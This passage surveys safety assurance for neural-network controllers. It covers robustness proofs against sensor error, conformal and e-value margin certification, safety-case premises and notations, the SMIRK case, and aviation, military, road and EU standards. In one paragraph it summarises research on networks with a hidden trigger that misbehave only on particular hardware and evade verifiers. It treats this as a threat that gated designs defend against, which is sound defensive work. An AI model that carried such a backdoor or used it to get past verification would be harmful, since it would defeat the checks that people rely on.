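In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) compute the smallest sensor error that can cause an accident. Their program builds a tree of possible futures in which each branch is an action. For each action, a verifier finds the smallest error in the reading that would make the network choose it. The program always extends the branch that needs the least error, so the first accident it reaches is the one that requires the smallest error. A designer can then compare this error with the sensor's specification.

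For a version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the smallest sensor error that could cause a failure was 0.63% of each input's range. If only the angle to the other aircraft was wrong, an error of about 5° was enough. Attack methods can make a system look safer than it is. In a pole-balancing task, the proved minimum was 1.6% of the range, but two of three published attacks found no failure below 13%, and the third found one at 1.65%.

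Krish and colleagues found accidents in four systems, and none came from a wrong reading at a single step. In the two aircraft systems, most accidents needed errors on more than three-quarters of the steps. This suggests that a persistent error is much more dangerous for such controllers than an occasional large one. But a single wrong reading can crash the gated cart once it has used up nearly all its margin, which its gate allows. The proof covers only one starting state at a time and, when the program searches forwards, a limited number of steps. Krish and colleagues searched for the worst starting state by sampling, which does not guarantee that they found it.

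### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a limit without assuming a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. The designer records n errors and takes the k-th smallest as the limit, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The next error then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. With 999 recorded errors and δ = 1%, the limit is the 990th smallest.

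The proof assumes only that the recorded errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so its chance of being among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1). Independent errors from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but errors that grow as a sensor drifts are not, because the latest one tends to be the largest.

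Even when the assumption holds, establishing a small failure probability requires a lot of data, as it does for Sinha and colleagues' monitor. Establishing the probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per reading calculated above would require 36 billion recorded errors, or 114 years of readings at ten per second.

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in control because consecutive readings resemble each other and the controller influences which readings come next. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) identifies this dependence between controller and data as the main difficulty. For example, suppose a designer records camera errors on a slow cart and uses them to set a narrow error limit. The limit allows the cart to drive faster, which blurs the images and pushes the errors past the limit.

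One remedy is to treat each run as one data point and record only its largest error. The resulting limit covers an entire new run if the controller and conditions are the same as in the recordings. But with 100 recorded runs, the lowest failure probability this method can guarantee is 1 in 101. That probability is also an average over all conditions, so if rain is rare, the limit could fail on most rainy days and still meet the guarantee.

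Other versions widen the limit after a violation and narrow it again when none occur. They control the long-run share of violations but guarantee little about any particular moment. In simulations of a robot in a maze, Trakas and colleagues set a target of 30% for the chance of exceeding the margin at the next step. The chance rose above the target at some point in 99.5% of runs with one adaptive method and in 65.5% with another.

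### Certifying a margin from incoming data

The method of Trakas and colleagues requires neither exchangeability nor recordings made in advance. The robot starts with a wide margin that engineers know to be safe and collects evidence for narrower ones as it drives. At every step, it calculates its loss, the amount by which the barrier function h fell below the model's prediction. A candidate margin c is adequate if the loss rarely exceeds c.

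For each candidate, the program tests the hypothesis that the chance of exceeding c is at least α at every step. It keeps a number called an e-value, which starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies this number by

1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded c and 0 if it did not, and λ sets how strongly each step counts. If the hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most 1, so the e-value has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however often the program looks. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the margin is adequate.

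With α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, each step without an exceedance multiplies the e-value by 1.05. After 62 such steps in a row, or about six seconds at ten steps a second, the e-value passes 20, which certifies the margin. An exceedance multiplies the e-value by 0.55, and the robot needs 13 steps without one to make up for it.

This certificate shows only that the chance was below α at some time in the past. To use the margin now, the program adds a limit on how much the risk can have risen since then, based on how far the state and the command have changed and how fast the disturbances can change. The engineers have to supply that limit. In the maze, with one choice of settings, the tightest limit let the robot reduce its average margin by 48% and finish in 51.3 s instead of 54.4 s, while the loosest let it reduce the margin by only 3%.

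In 200 simulated runs for each setting, the chance of exceeding the margin never rose above the target, but that target was 30% per step. For δ = 0.2, the paper's formula for the chance of leaving the safe set gives a useless bound of 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate. Much smaller targets would take far longer to certify. With the highest permitted λ and no exceedances, the number of steps needed equals the number of failure-free trials in Kalra and Paddock's formula. For the target of 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ and δ = 0.05, that is again about 340 years.

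The method also assumes that the robot observes its state exactly. It can detect errors in the model of the plant, such as weak brakes or a slippery floor, but not every sensor error. If the cart's sensor always overstates the distance to the wall by 0.5 m, the predicted distance and the next measured distance are both too long by the same amount, so the difference between them is unaffected. The losses stay small, and the program certifies a narrow margin even though the cart is 0.5 m closer to the wall than its sensor indicates.

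## The safety argument, premise by premise

A constant error of 0.5 m in the cart's range sensor leaves every proof about the cart valid and can still send it into the wall. To find all the assumptions that can fail in this way, it helps to write out the whole argument that a cart with a gate never hits the wall. It has seven premises:

1. The safe set captures the hazards, so a cart that stays in it harms nobody.
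2. The true distance always lies within the sensor error set around the reading.
3. The plant model contains the real behaviour, so the cart's next state is always one that the model allows.
4. The proofs are correct, and the software computes what they describe.
5. No command reaches the motor without passing through the gate, and the gate decides in time.
6. The fallback works from every state in which the gate refuses a command.
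7. Operating conditions stay within those assumed, or the cart detects the change in time to stop.

The cart starts in the recoverable set, and if all seven premises hold, the gate and the fallback keep it there. An accident can therefore happen only if at least one premise is false.

Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as field data and expert judgement. The cart needs several of them:

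| Premise | Usual evidence | What a robustness certificate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Inspection, accident records | Nothing |
| Sensor error | Measurement | Nothing about the sensor, but a limit on how far its errors can change the network's output |
| Plant model | Measurement | Nothing |
| Proofs and software | Proof, independent checks | It is one of the proofs |
| Gate | Inspection, proof, timing tests | Nothing |
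| Fallback | Proof, brake tests, field data | Sometimes fewer refusals |
| Operating conditions | Field data, monitoring | Nothing |

In a design without a gate, such as VerSAILLE, a proof that the network always obeys the control envelope replaces the premises about the gate and the fallback, but the argument still needs the other five. Zheng and colleagues point out that a verified property of a model provides practical assurance only when someone connects it to the requirements of the whole system.

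### Hazards, sensors and the plant model

No proof can show that a list of hazards is complete. Engineers search for hazards by inspection. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, a team goes through the flows of data or material in a design and asks what would happen if each one were missing, late or wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, did a HAZOP for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They found that a wrong object label could lead to erratic navigation and then a collision.

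The cart's safe set accounts only for the wall, not for a person who steps onto the track or a load that slides off under full braking. Kim and colleagues object that predefined unsafe sets often fail in unstructured surroundings. The best reply is to give the surroundings more structure, for example with a fence that keeps people off the track, but a robot that works in people's homes does not have this option.

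The sensor premise requires an error limit that holds for billions of readings, which no practical number of measurements can confirm. Chow and colleagues point out that camera perception also lacks a clear specification to verify against. Engineers use machine learning for it because nobody can write down what the output should be for every image.

A designer can compare sensors that work on different principles. If the wheels have rolled 0.4 m towards the wall and the range reading has not fallen by about that much, the gate should refuse the command. This check catches frozen readings and most stray reflections, but not a constant bias.

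The plant model is also based on a limited number of tests, and Kim and colleagues doubt that models of robots in unstructured surroundings are accurate enough. However, some errors in the model are easier to notice than errors in the sensor. If full braking slows the cart at 2.85 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², the difference shows up in the wheel speed, and the gate can use the lower figure from then on. This difference is measurable only when the cart brakes hard, so an operator should make a test stop at the start of each shift, well away from the wall.

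### Proofs, the gate and the fallback

A correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs on the chip, because of rounding or deliberate tampering. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular hardware. The networks contain a hidden trigger, a sum that different chips round differently. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

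Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic with a bounded rounding error as a possible solution, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert have used a bound of this kind to extend their proofs to the deployed code. A gate is a more general solution because it tests the command that the chip produced. A hidden switch in the network can then cause refusals but cannot get an unsafe command past the gate, provided the gate's own short calculation is correct.

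This makes the gate part of what Chow and colleagues call the trusted base, the components on which safety depends. They note that leaving everything else out of the base needs its own justification. The base also includes the operating system under the gate, its clock and the motor driver. A maintenance switch that connects the network directly to the motor would bypass the gate.

Proving such software correct is possible but takes a lot of work. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 10,000 lines of code, and verifying it took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. At the same ratio, the 82-line lidar check described earlier would need about 1,600 lines of proof, and the 2,231-line controller about 45,000. A designer can reduce the dependence on software by making the motor driver brake whenever a newly approved command fails to arrive in time,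 so that the cart stops if the gate crashes.

The main worry about the fallback is how often it has to act. At 20 refusals an hour, even a reliable fallback can fail every few weeks. But frequent use also produces evidence quickly. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it takes about 30,000 uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. One cart reaches that number in 62 days at that rate. The stops have to include some at top speed with a full load, because easier stops are a poor test for worn brakes.

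### Changing conditions

Engineers gather evidence on particular floors, with particular loads and software versions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term contextual doubt for uncertainty about outside factors that the developer cannot control, and suggests monitoring the safety case during operation. Zheng and colleagues propose that each component have a written contract stating its assumptions about conditions such as sensor quality, delays and surroundings. Engineers would update the contract along with the model. For automated valet parking, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a safety argument in a formal language, so that a program can compute confidence values and link them to evidence from operation.

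Monitoring for possible causes of trouble catches only the causes someone has thought of. A thermometer can warn of ice but not of spilled oil. It is therefore better to monitor the premises themselves. Weak braking shows up in the measured deceleration, whether the cause is ice, oil or wear.

### How the premises combine

Because an accident requires at least one false premise, the probability of an accident in any given hour satisfies

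P(accident) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇,

where pᵢ is the probability that premise i is false at some point in that hour. This rule, Boole's inequality, does not require the failures to be independent. If two premises fail together, the sum counts that case twice, which only makes the limit more cautious. Multiplying the probabilities would be a mistake here, because one false premise is enough to break the argument.

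The table applies the rule to the cart, with the sensor error limit widened to 0.33 m. The figures for the gate and for operating conditions are invented for the example.

| What fails | Probability per hour |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise exceeds 0.33 m | 10⁻⁶ |
| A command bypasses the gate, or the gate acts late | 10⁻⁵ |
| Conditions change without detection | 10⁻⁴ |
| The fallback fails | 2 × 10⁻³ |
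| Total | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |

The fallback accounts for 95% of the total. Making it ten times as reliable would lower the total by 85%, while a perfect sensor would lower it by only 0.05%. The sum of the seven terms is always between the largest term and seven times that term, so improving the other premises can't bring the total below the figure for the weakest one.

Which premise is weakest depends on what the designer has included. The sensor figure covers only Gaussian noise. If one reading in 100,000 is a stray reflection, the sensor term rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.36, far more than all the other terms. Most such readings would do no harm, but the designer would need evidence of that before using a lower figure.

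The table omits the hazards, the plant model and the proofs because each of these premises is either true or false from the start, and doesn't fail at random from hour to hour. Suppose an expert is 99% sure the brake model is right. Adding the remaining 1% to the sum raises the limit for the first hour to 1.2%. The 1% counts only once however long the cart runs, while the other terms accumulate. But it is ten million times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a more precise certificate for the network would not reduce it. A safety case should therefore report such doubts separately, by stating that the accident rate is below a given figure if the model is right, and that the expert is 99% sure it is.

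### What "90% of test inputs certified" means

Papers on robustness usually report the share of test inputs for which a verifier found a certificate. A result of 90% is therefore not a 90% probability of safe operation.

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) works out what such a figure guarantees for a classifier. If the figure is certified accuracy, which counts an input only if it is both certified and correctly classified, it is a lower limit on the network's accuracy when an adversary may change every input by up to ε. This holds for inputs from the same source as the test data, provided that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart and the correct label does not change within ε. The test set gives only an estimate of this limit. If 90 of 100 test inputs count, Hoeffding's bound gives 95% confidence only that the true share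 is at least 78%.

Even an exact 90% would be a rate per image, not per hour. At ten images a second, 3,600 images an hour would have no guarantee. Many of these would do no harm, but an accident can still follow a certified image, because the brakes can fail even when the label is correct.

The share of inputs that receive a certificate also depends on chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks' accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At the perturbation size where the networks differed most, the share of inputs with a certificate averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across networks.

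A network's share of certified inputs may not carry over to new inputs, although each certificate remains valid for its own input and network. Picking the network with the highest share would have worked for the digits, because networks that did well on one half of the test inputs also did well on the other half. But for detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31.

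### Weighting regions by how often they occur

Suppose a test set contains 900 images from dry days and 100 from rainy ones, and a verifier certifies all the dry images and none of the rainy ones. It certifies 90% of the test set. At a site where 40% of the camera's images show rain, the verifier would certify only 60% of them if it kept failing on rain.

Reliability models correct for this with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into m small cells and calculate

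λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m.

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the share of that cell that the network misclassifies, and λ is the probability that it misclassifies the next input. An output counts as a success only if it matches the correct label.

They first tried the model on a network that sorted points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, each slightly smaller than the shortest distance between points of different classes, so that each cell should have a single correct label. They estimated the profile from the density of the data and the error in each cell from random samples. The unweighted average error was 0.0030, but the average weighted by the profile was 0.0049, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network made most of its mistakes. At ten inputs a second,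 an error rate of 0.0049 gives about 176 wrong answers an hour.

A certificate can replace the random samples in a cell. If it covers only part of the cell, a cautious designer counts the rest as errors. This works with two inputs but fails for images. A small colour image has 3,072 dimensions, and a certificate that covers 90% of a cell's width in each dimension covers only 0.9³⁰⁷² of its volume, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Dong and colleagues therefore used sampling for images, so most of their evidence is statistical.

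The model assumes that the data reflect actual use, although developers often collect training data in equal amounts for each class. For cells without any data, the model treats the network's majority answer as the correct label. If the network is consistently wrong in such a cell, the model counts those mistakes as successes.

Dong and colleagues connected λ to accidents with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. For the underwater robot, one path runs from a wrong label to a loss of safe distance. They suggest using human divers' performance as the safety target, but note that there may be too little data on it. Their argument covers only the labelling of objects, and they leave the robot's other perception tasks, such as locating and tracking objects, for later work.

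### The dispute over small-perturbation robustness

Mangal and colleagues regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. If a meaningless change to an image alters the network's answer, the network must be relying on features unrelated to the object. Testing against known attacks offers little protection against new ones, whereas a certificate covers every attack within ε. A system can also reject inputs it cannot certify.

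They argue that robustness can also improve the safety of the whole machine. In studies of camera-guided systems, more accurate perception led to stronger safety guarantees, and networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust. This evidence is indirect, and training for robustness can also worsen performance. When Dong and colleagues trained a wheeled robot's traffic-sign recognition network for robustness, its average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81.

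Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) are sceptical in *Position*. A certificate does not show that the network's answer is right, so even an image that an attacker has already altered can be certified. Attackers can also make changes the certificate does not cover, such as rotations, and can use the certificates themselves to guide their search. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions, and warn of "security theater". Mangal and colleagues concede that the practical impact of this research is unclear and that few developers use certified defences.

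Both sides agree that a certificate proves the network is right about a disturbed input if it is right about the undisturbed input and the disturbance is within ε. How useful this is depends on the sensor. Engineers can measure a range sensor's typical errors, which are small enough to certify. Ordinary camera noise already exceeds the largest ε that verifiers can usually certify, and rain or glare causes far larger changes. Certificates for camera images are therefore currently weak evidence of safe operation. They are more useful against an attacker who makes small, deliberate changes, which random testing would probably miss.

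### Writing the argument down

A safety case can contain hundreds of claims and test reports, so engineers usually draw its structure. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly developed in 1998, is one of the most widely used notations. It arranges the argument as a tree, in which goals are claims, strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions point to evidence. Part of the cart's tree might look like this:

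- Goal: the cart never hits the wall
  - Context: fenced track, dry level floor, software version 2
  - Strategy: argue from the seven premises
    - Goal: full braking slows the cart at 2.9 m/s² or more
      - Solution: report on 30,000 test stops
    - Goal: the sensor error never exceeds 0.33 m
      - Undeveloped

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that a hollow diamond marks an undeveloped goal, which makes gaps easy to see. A solution is only a reference to data, so someone still has to argue that 30,000 stops are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) shows a marker for this purpose that attaches a statement of confidence to a claim. Formal proof often supports only a small part of the tree. In an example from *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), a verification result supports one goal and expert opinion supports the others.

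GSN does not specify which evidence to collect. Researchers at the University of York filled this gap for machine-learning components with *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage includes a pattern for its part of the argument, and developers return to earlier stages if a later one reveals a problem. A certificate can serve as evidence in the verification stage. The process starts from the safety requirements of the whole machine, so engineers have to identify the hazards beforehand.

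A tidy tree can make a weak argument look strong, so in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to record defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false, and what they did about each one. For the cart's sensor, one defeater is that the light may pass through a glass door. The developers can resolve it, for example by covering the glass, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

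Some engineers measure confidence by counting the doubts, called defeaters, that they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 6|7 means that developers have resolved six of seven defeaters. The notation has critics, and the count does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. Developers with a score of 6|7 may have resolved six trivial doubts and left open the one about stray reflections, which outweighs everything else in the cart's sum.

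### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for a learned component, released along with the software. SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system mentioned earlier, runs in a car simulator. Its network finds objects in camera images, and a separate check for inputs unlike the training data addresses the premise about operating conditions.

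Borg and colleagues followed all six stages of AMLAS, which require 34 pieces of evidence, such as requirements, data sets and test results. The safety case became large even though they chose very simple operating conditions. It contains no robustness certificate. They relied on testing because it is much more mature than formal verification for networks of this kind. They also excluded deliberate attacks, which is where certificates are most useful.

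They report three main lessons. Synthetic images were especially problematic as negative examples, which teach the network what is not a pedestrian, because a simulator contains only the objects someone has modelled. Measuring how well a network detects objects was unintuitive, and the team needed training to do it properly. The formula for choosing between trained networks encodes trade-offs, such as how many false alarms to accept for each extra pedestrian detected, so the whole team has to agree on it.

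The argument covers SMIRK in its simulator. To apply the argument to a real car, engineers would need new evidence about the camera, the brakes and how pedestrians behave on real roads.

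## What standards and regulators ask for

A body outside the manufacturer has to accept the safety argument for an aircraft, and in some cases for a machine, before it can go into service. As of December 2026, none of the main rules and standards requires a robustness certificate. Aviation guidance comes closest, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regards formal methods, the mathematical proof techniques that can produce such certificates, as a promising source of evidence about neural networks.

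### Law, guidance and voluntary standards

Manufacturers must obey the law but can choose whether to follow a standard. Following a recognised standard is often the easiest way to show that a product complies with the law. Authorities also publish guidance on what evidence applicants should provide, but it is not legally binding.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, is guidance that sets numbered objectives and suggests ways to meet them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA applies these objectives to early projects through special conditions, because general rules do not exist yet.

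EASA began proposing those rules in November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. A third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment from June to August, adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. EASA's (2026) paper for an aviation conference in September still lists the specifications and the third issue as proposals.

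### Generalisation, stability and robustness

A network that performs well in development may do worse in operation. EASA therefore wants applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. If G is the difference between the two error rates, the applicant has to find a tolerance ε and a small probability δ for which

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

The concept paper gives a classical bound as an example:

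G < √((D·ln(2N/D) + ln(1/δ)) / N).

N is the number of training examples, and D, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the chosen type of network is. With a million examples, D = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.23. A network that is wrong on 1% of its training examples could then be wrong on up to 24% of inputs in service. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to bounds computed from a large separate test set. With a million representative test inputs, Hoeffding's bound puts the error rate in service within 0.14 percentage points of the test result, with 95% confidence. A local robustness certificate can't replace this evidence, because it doesn't show how often the network will be wrong on new inputs.

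EASA divides what researchers usually call robustness into two objectives. Stability covers ordinary input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and robustness covers adverse conditions, such as fog in front of a camera, inputs unlike the training data and deliberate attacks. A robustness certificate for the cart's range sensor would mainly support the stability objective. To do so, the perturbation set would have to match the sensor's real noise, and the proof would have to cover all the stated operating conditions, not just a few readings.

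EASA mentions formal methods under the robustness objective but describes them as limited to local evaluations. This is out of date for small networks, since verifiers can now prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks over whole regions of inputs. The description still fits most camera networks. EASA also suggests using optimisation tools to find inputs that fool a network and adding them to the training data, so a failed attempt at a certificate can also be useful if it finds such an input.

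Engineers then have to convert the trained network into code for the aircraft's computer. EASA expects them to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods, to show that the conversion preserved the network's properties. They also have to repeat the stability and robustness checks on the converted network, which addresses the rounding problem that can invalidate a correct certificate.

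If the evidence about training and explainability is incomplete, EASA suggests monitoring the network's output and switching to a traditional backup, which amounts to a gate and a fallback. More critical functions have a greater need for these measures, but a backup cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment or information security.

In service, the system has to check that its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the network's performance is guaranteed. It also has to record enough data to reconstruct what happened before a deviation. On the cart, a log of readings, commands and refusals would supply much of that data.

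### ED-324/ARP6983 and the limit on criticality

Aviation grades components by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

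The standard's target date has already slipped. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave the target as June 2026. By the time of the presentation, SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had just invited more.

According to that presentation, the first issue will cover only supervised learning that finishes before the network goes into service, and only components up to level C. A network that moved an airliner's control surfaces would normally fall under level A, so its developers could not use the standard however good their proofs were. Developers of a controller trained by reinforcement learning, such as CARRL, could not use it either. A network that learns to imitate a model predictive controller would qualify if its failure were not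 serious enough to require a level above C. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027.

EASA initially applies similar limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. This matters for gated designs because engineers might hope that a level A gate lets them treat the network behind it as far less critical.

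The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small network that recommends cruising altitudes complies with existing rules. The network is at level D and only advises the pilot, so this precedent is weak evidence of how the FAA would treat networks that command actuators directly.

### A command filter under US military criteria

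In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined whether a gate can satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria, which was not written with gates in mind. Under the handbook, the usual safety argument is that a verified controller and a verified vehicle together make a safe aircraft. This assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly, which is impractical for a large neural network.

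Rowanhill and colleagues added a filter that alters unsafe commands as little as possible. The argument then needs fewer properties from the network and the vehicle, but the filter needs verification of its own. They went through the criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook one by one. Where the handbook's own method of showing compliance was practical, they kept it. Two criteria needed a new method:

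- **Criterion 14.3.3** requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. The filter satisfies it only in part, because it prevents only the hazards that its safety constraints describe.
- **Criterion 15.2.3** requires a plan for integrating the software and verifying all its functions. Rowanhill and colleagues found no limitation on meeting it by argument.

On the cart, the filter would cover a collision with the wall but not a load that slides off under full braking.

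The new method starts from the claim that the network and filter together keep the vehicle within its safety constraints, even when the network's command is unsafe. To support this, engineers have to show that every command passes through the filter and that the filter finds a safe command in time. They also have to show that each barrier function is correct and that a single command can satisfy all the barrier functions at once. This last condition can fail even when each barrier function can be satisfied on its own, for example if one allows only a left turn and another allows only a right turn.

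The full argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Proofs and other mathematical analysis form the largest group, and the others include simulations, expert reviews, limits on disturbances and records of known delays. Someone in authority has to sign off on the safety constraints.

This plan for compliance is not an approval. Rowanhill and colleagues worked with an abstract design instead of a particular aircraft, and they had no time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6 on systems and control behaviour. They stress that regulators and other experts would have to examine the arguments.

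### Safety Nets: checking every grid point

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center instead use a table to correct the network's mistakes. They use two simplified collision-avoidance systems. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. Both start from reference tables that contain the right advice for every point on a grid of situations. Tables for the full systems need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 0.5 GB. A network can store the advice more compactly but makes some mistakes.

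A Safety Net removes those mistakes in four steps:

1. Engineers train the network on every grid point. Overfitting, normally a fault, does no harm here, because the network only has to reproduce a known table.
2. They run the network on every grid point and compare its advice with the reference.
3. They store each point where the two differ, together with the correct advice.
4. In flight, the system rounds its input to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the store, the system returns the stored advice. Otherwise it asks the network.

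HCAS uses 40 networks with 53,792 points each, and VCAS uses nine with about 4.05 million each. On average, the HCAS networks were right on 99.65% of the points and the VCAS networks on 97.77%, which leaves roughly 7,500 corrections to store for HCAS and 800,000 for VCAS. A less accurate network would only add to the stored corrections. On a desktop processor, an answer took 20 μs for HCAS and 46 μs for VCAS, far less than the one-second cycle of the real systems.

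The resulting systems occupy 4.8 and 223 MiB. Christensen and colleagues compare this with the 4 GiB of the full table, but that comparison overstates the saving. The system returns only one piece of advice per grid point, so a plain list with one byte per point would store the same advice in about 2 and 35 MiB. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce VCAS to 20 MiB. The network could become more useful for the full systems, whose tables are much larger, but nobody has built a Safety Net of that size.

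#### What the comparison proves

The comparison proves that the system gives the reference advice at every grid point, but not that this advice is safe. If the table contains a mistake, the Safety Net will reproduce it.

Between grid points, the guarantee depends on rounding. HCAS has a grid point for every 9° of bearing, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's direction by up to 4.5°. That is close to the 5° error that made a version of ACAS Xu fail in tests by Krish and colleagues. Although they tested a different system, their result shows that rounding of this size needs its own justification.

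For the cart, a designer could avoid this problem by always rounding the distance down and the speed up. Any command that is safe at the resulting grid point is also safe in the true state, because the cart is no closer and no faster than at the grid point. Collision avoidance has no rounding direction that is always safe, since an intruder further to the left may be more or less dangerous.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, that used verifiers to cover the space between grid points. It divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes. If a verifier produced a proof, much like a robustness certificate, that the network's advice matched the table's throughout a box, the system could use the network's output there. Otherwise it used the table. The proofs covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

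#### How it maps to EASA's objectives

Christensen and colleagues list 11 EASA objectives that a Safety Net fully or partly meets. It best meets those on generalisation, because there are no new inputs on the grid and the generalisation gap there is exactly zero. It also does well on the objectives that require checking the network against its requirements, because the table is the requirement and the comparison covers every entry.

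Their claim about stability is weaker, because even if the network agrees with the table, sensor noise can move the input to a neighbouring grid point with different advice. To show that this is harmless, engineers would have to examine the table as well as the network. The researchers also devised the mapping themselves, and EASA has not ruled on it.

Engineers also have to repeat the comparison on the aircraft's computer because chips round numbers differently. At the desktop speed, comparing all 36 million VCAS points would take about half an hour.

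#### Why the input space has to be small

As in other grid methods, each new input multiplies the number of points. HCAS needs relatively few points partly because it fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would require about 1.2 billion points per network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS.

The method cannot work for camera images, because the number of possible images is enormous and there is no table of correct answers. It suits small controllers that imitate a slower method, if engineers trust that slower method enough to treat its output as the specification.

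### Road vehicles and machinery

For road vehicles, the main standard on AI safety is ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a broken chip, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in the rain. A manufacturer following ISO/PAS 8800 has to derive safety requirements for the learned component, support them with an assurance argument and plan safety measures for its use on the road. A robustness certificate can support that argument where small input changes matter, but the standard does not require one.

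ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have also published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI across industries. It classifies systems by how AI affects the safety function, and a network that carries out the safety function itself needs far more evidence than one that cannot interfere with it. The report discusses supervising a network with conventional components. It contains no binding requirements, and a follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to supply more specific requirements.

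The standard most closely related to robustness certificates is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), which describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. It does not set the size of perturbation that a network controlling a brake or a robot arm must tolerate. Engineers have to determine that size from the sensor and the physical system being controlled.

EU law is binding but less specific about methods. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Control systems of this kind must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. They must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show that data to authorities.

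The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, including machinery, that need outside assessment. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of robustness, which can be achieved partly through backup plans. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against inputs designed to fool the system. The Act doesn't set a value of ε or require a particular kind of proof.

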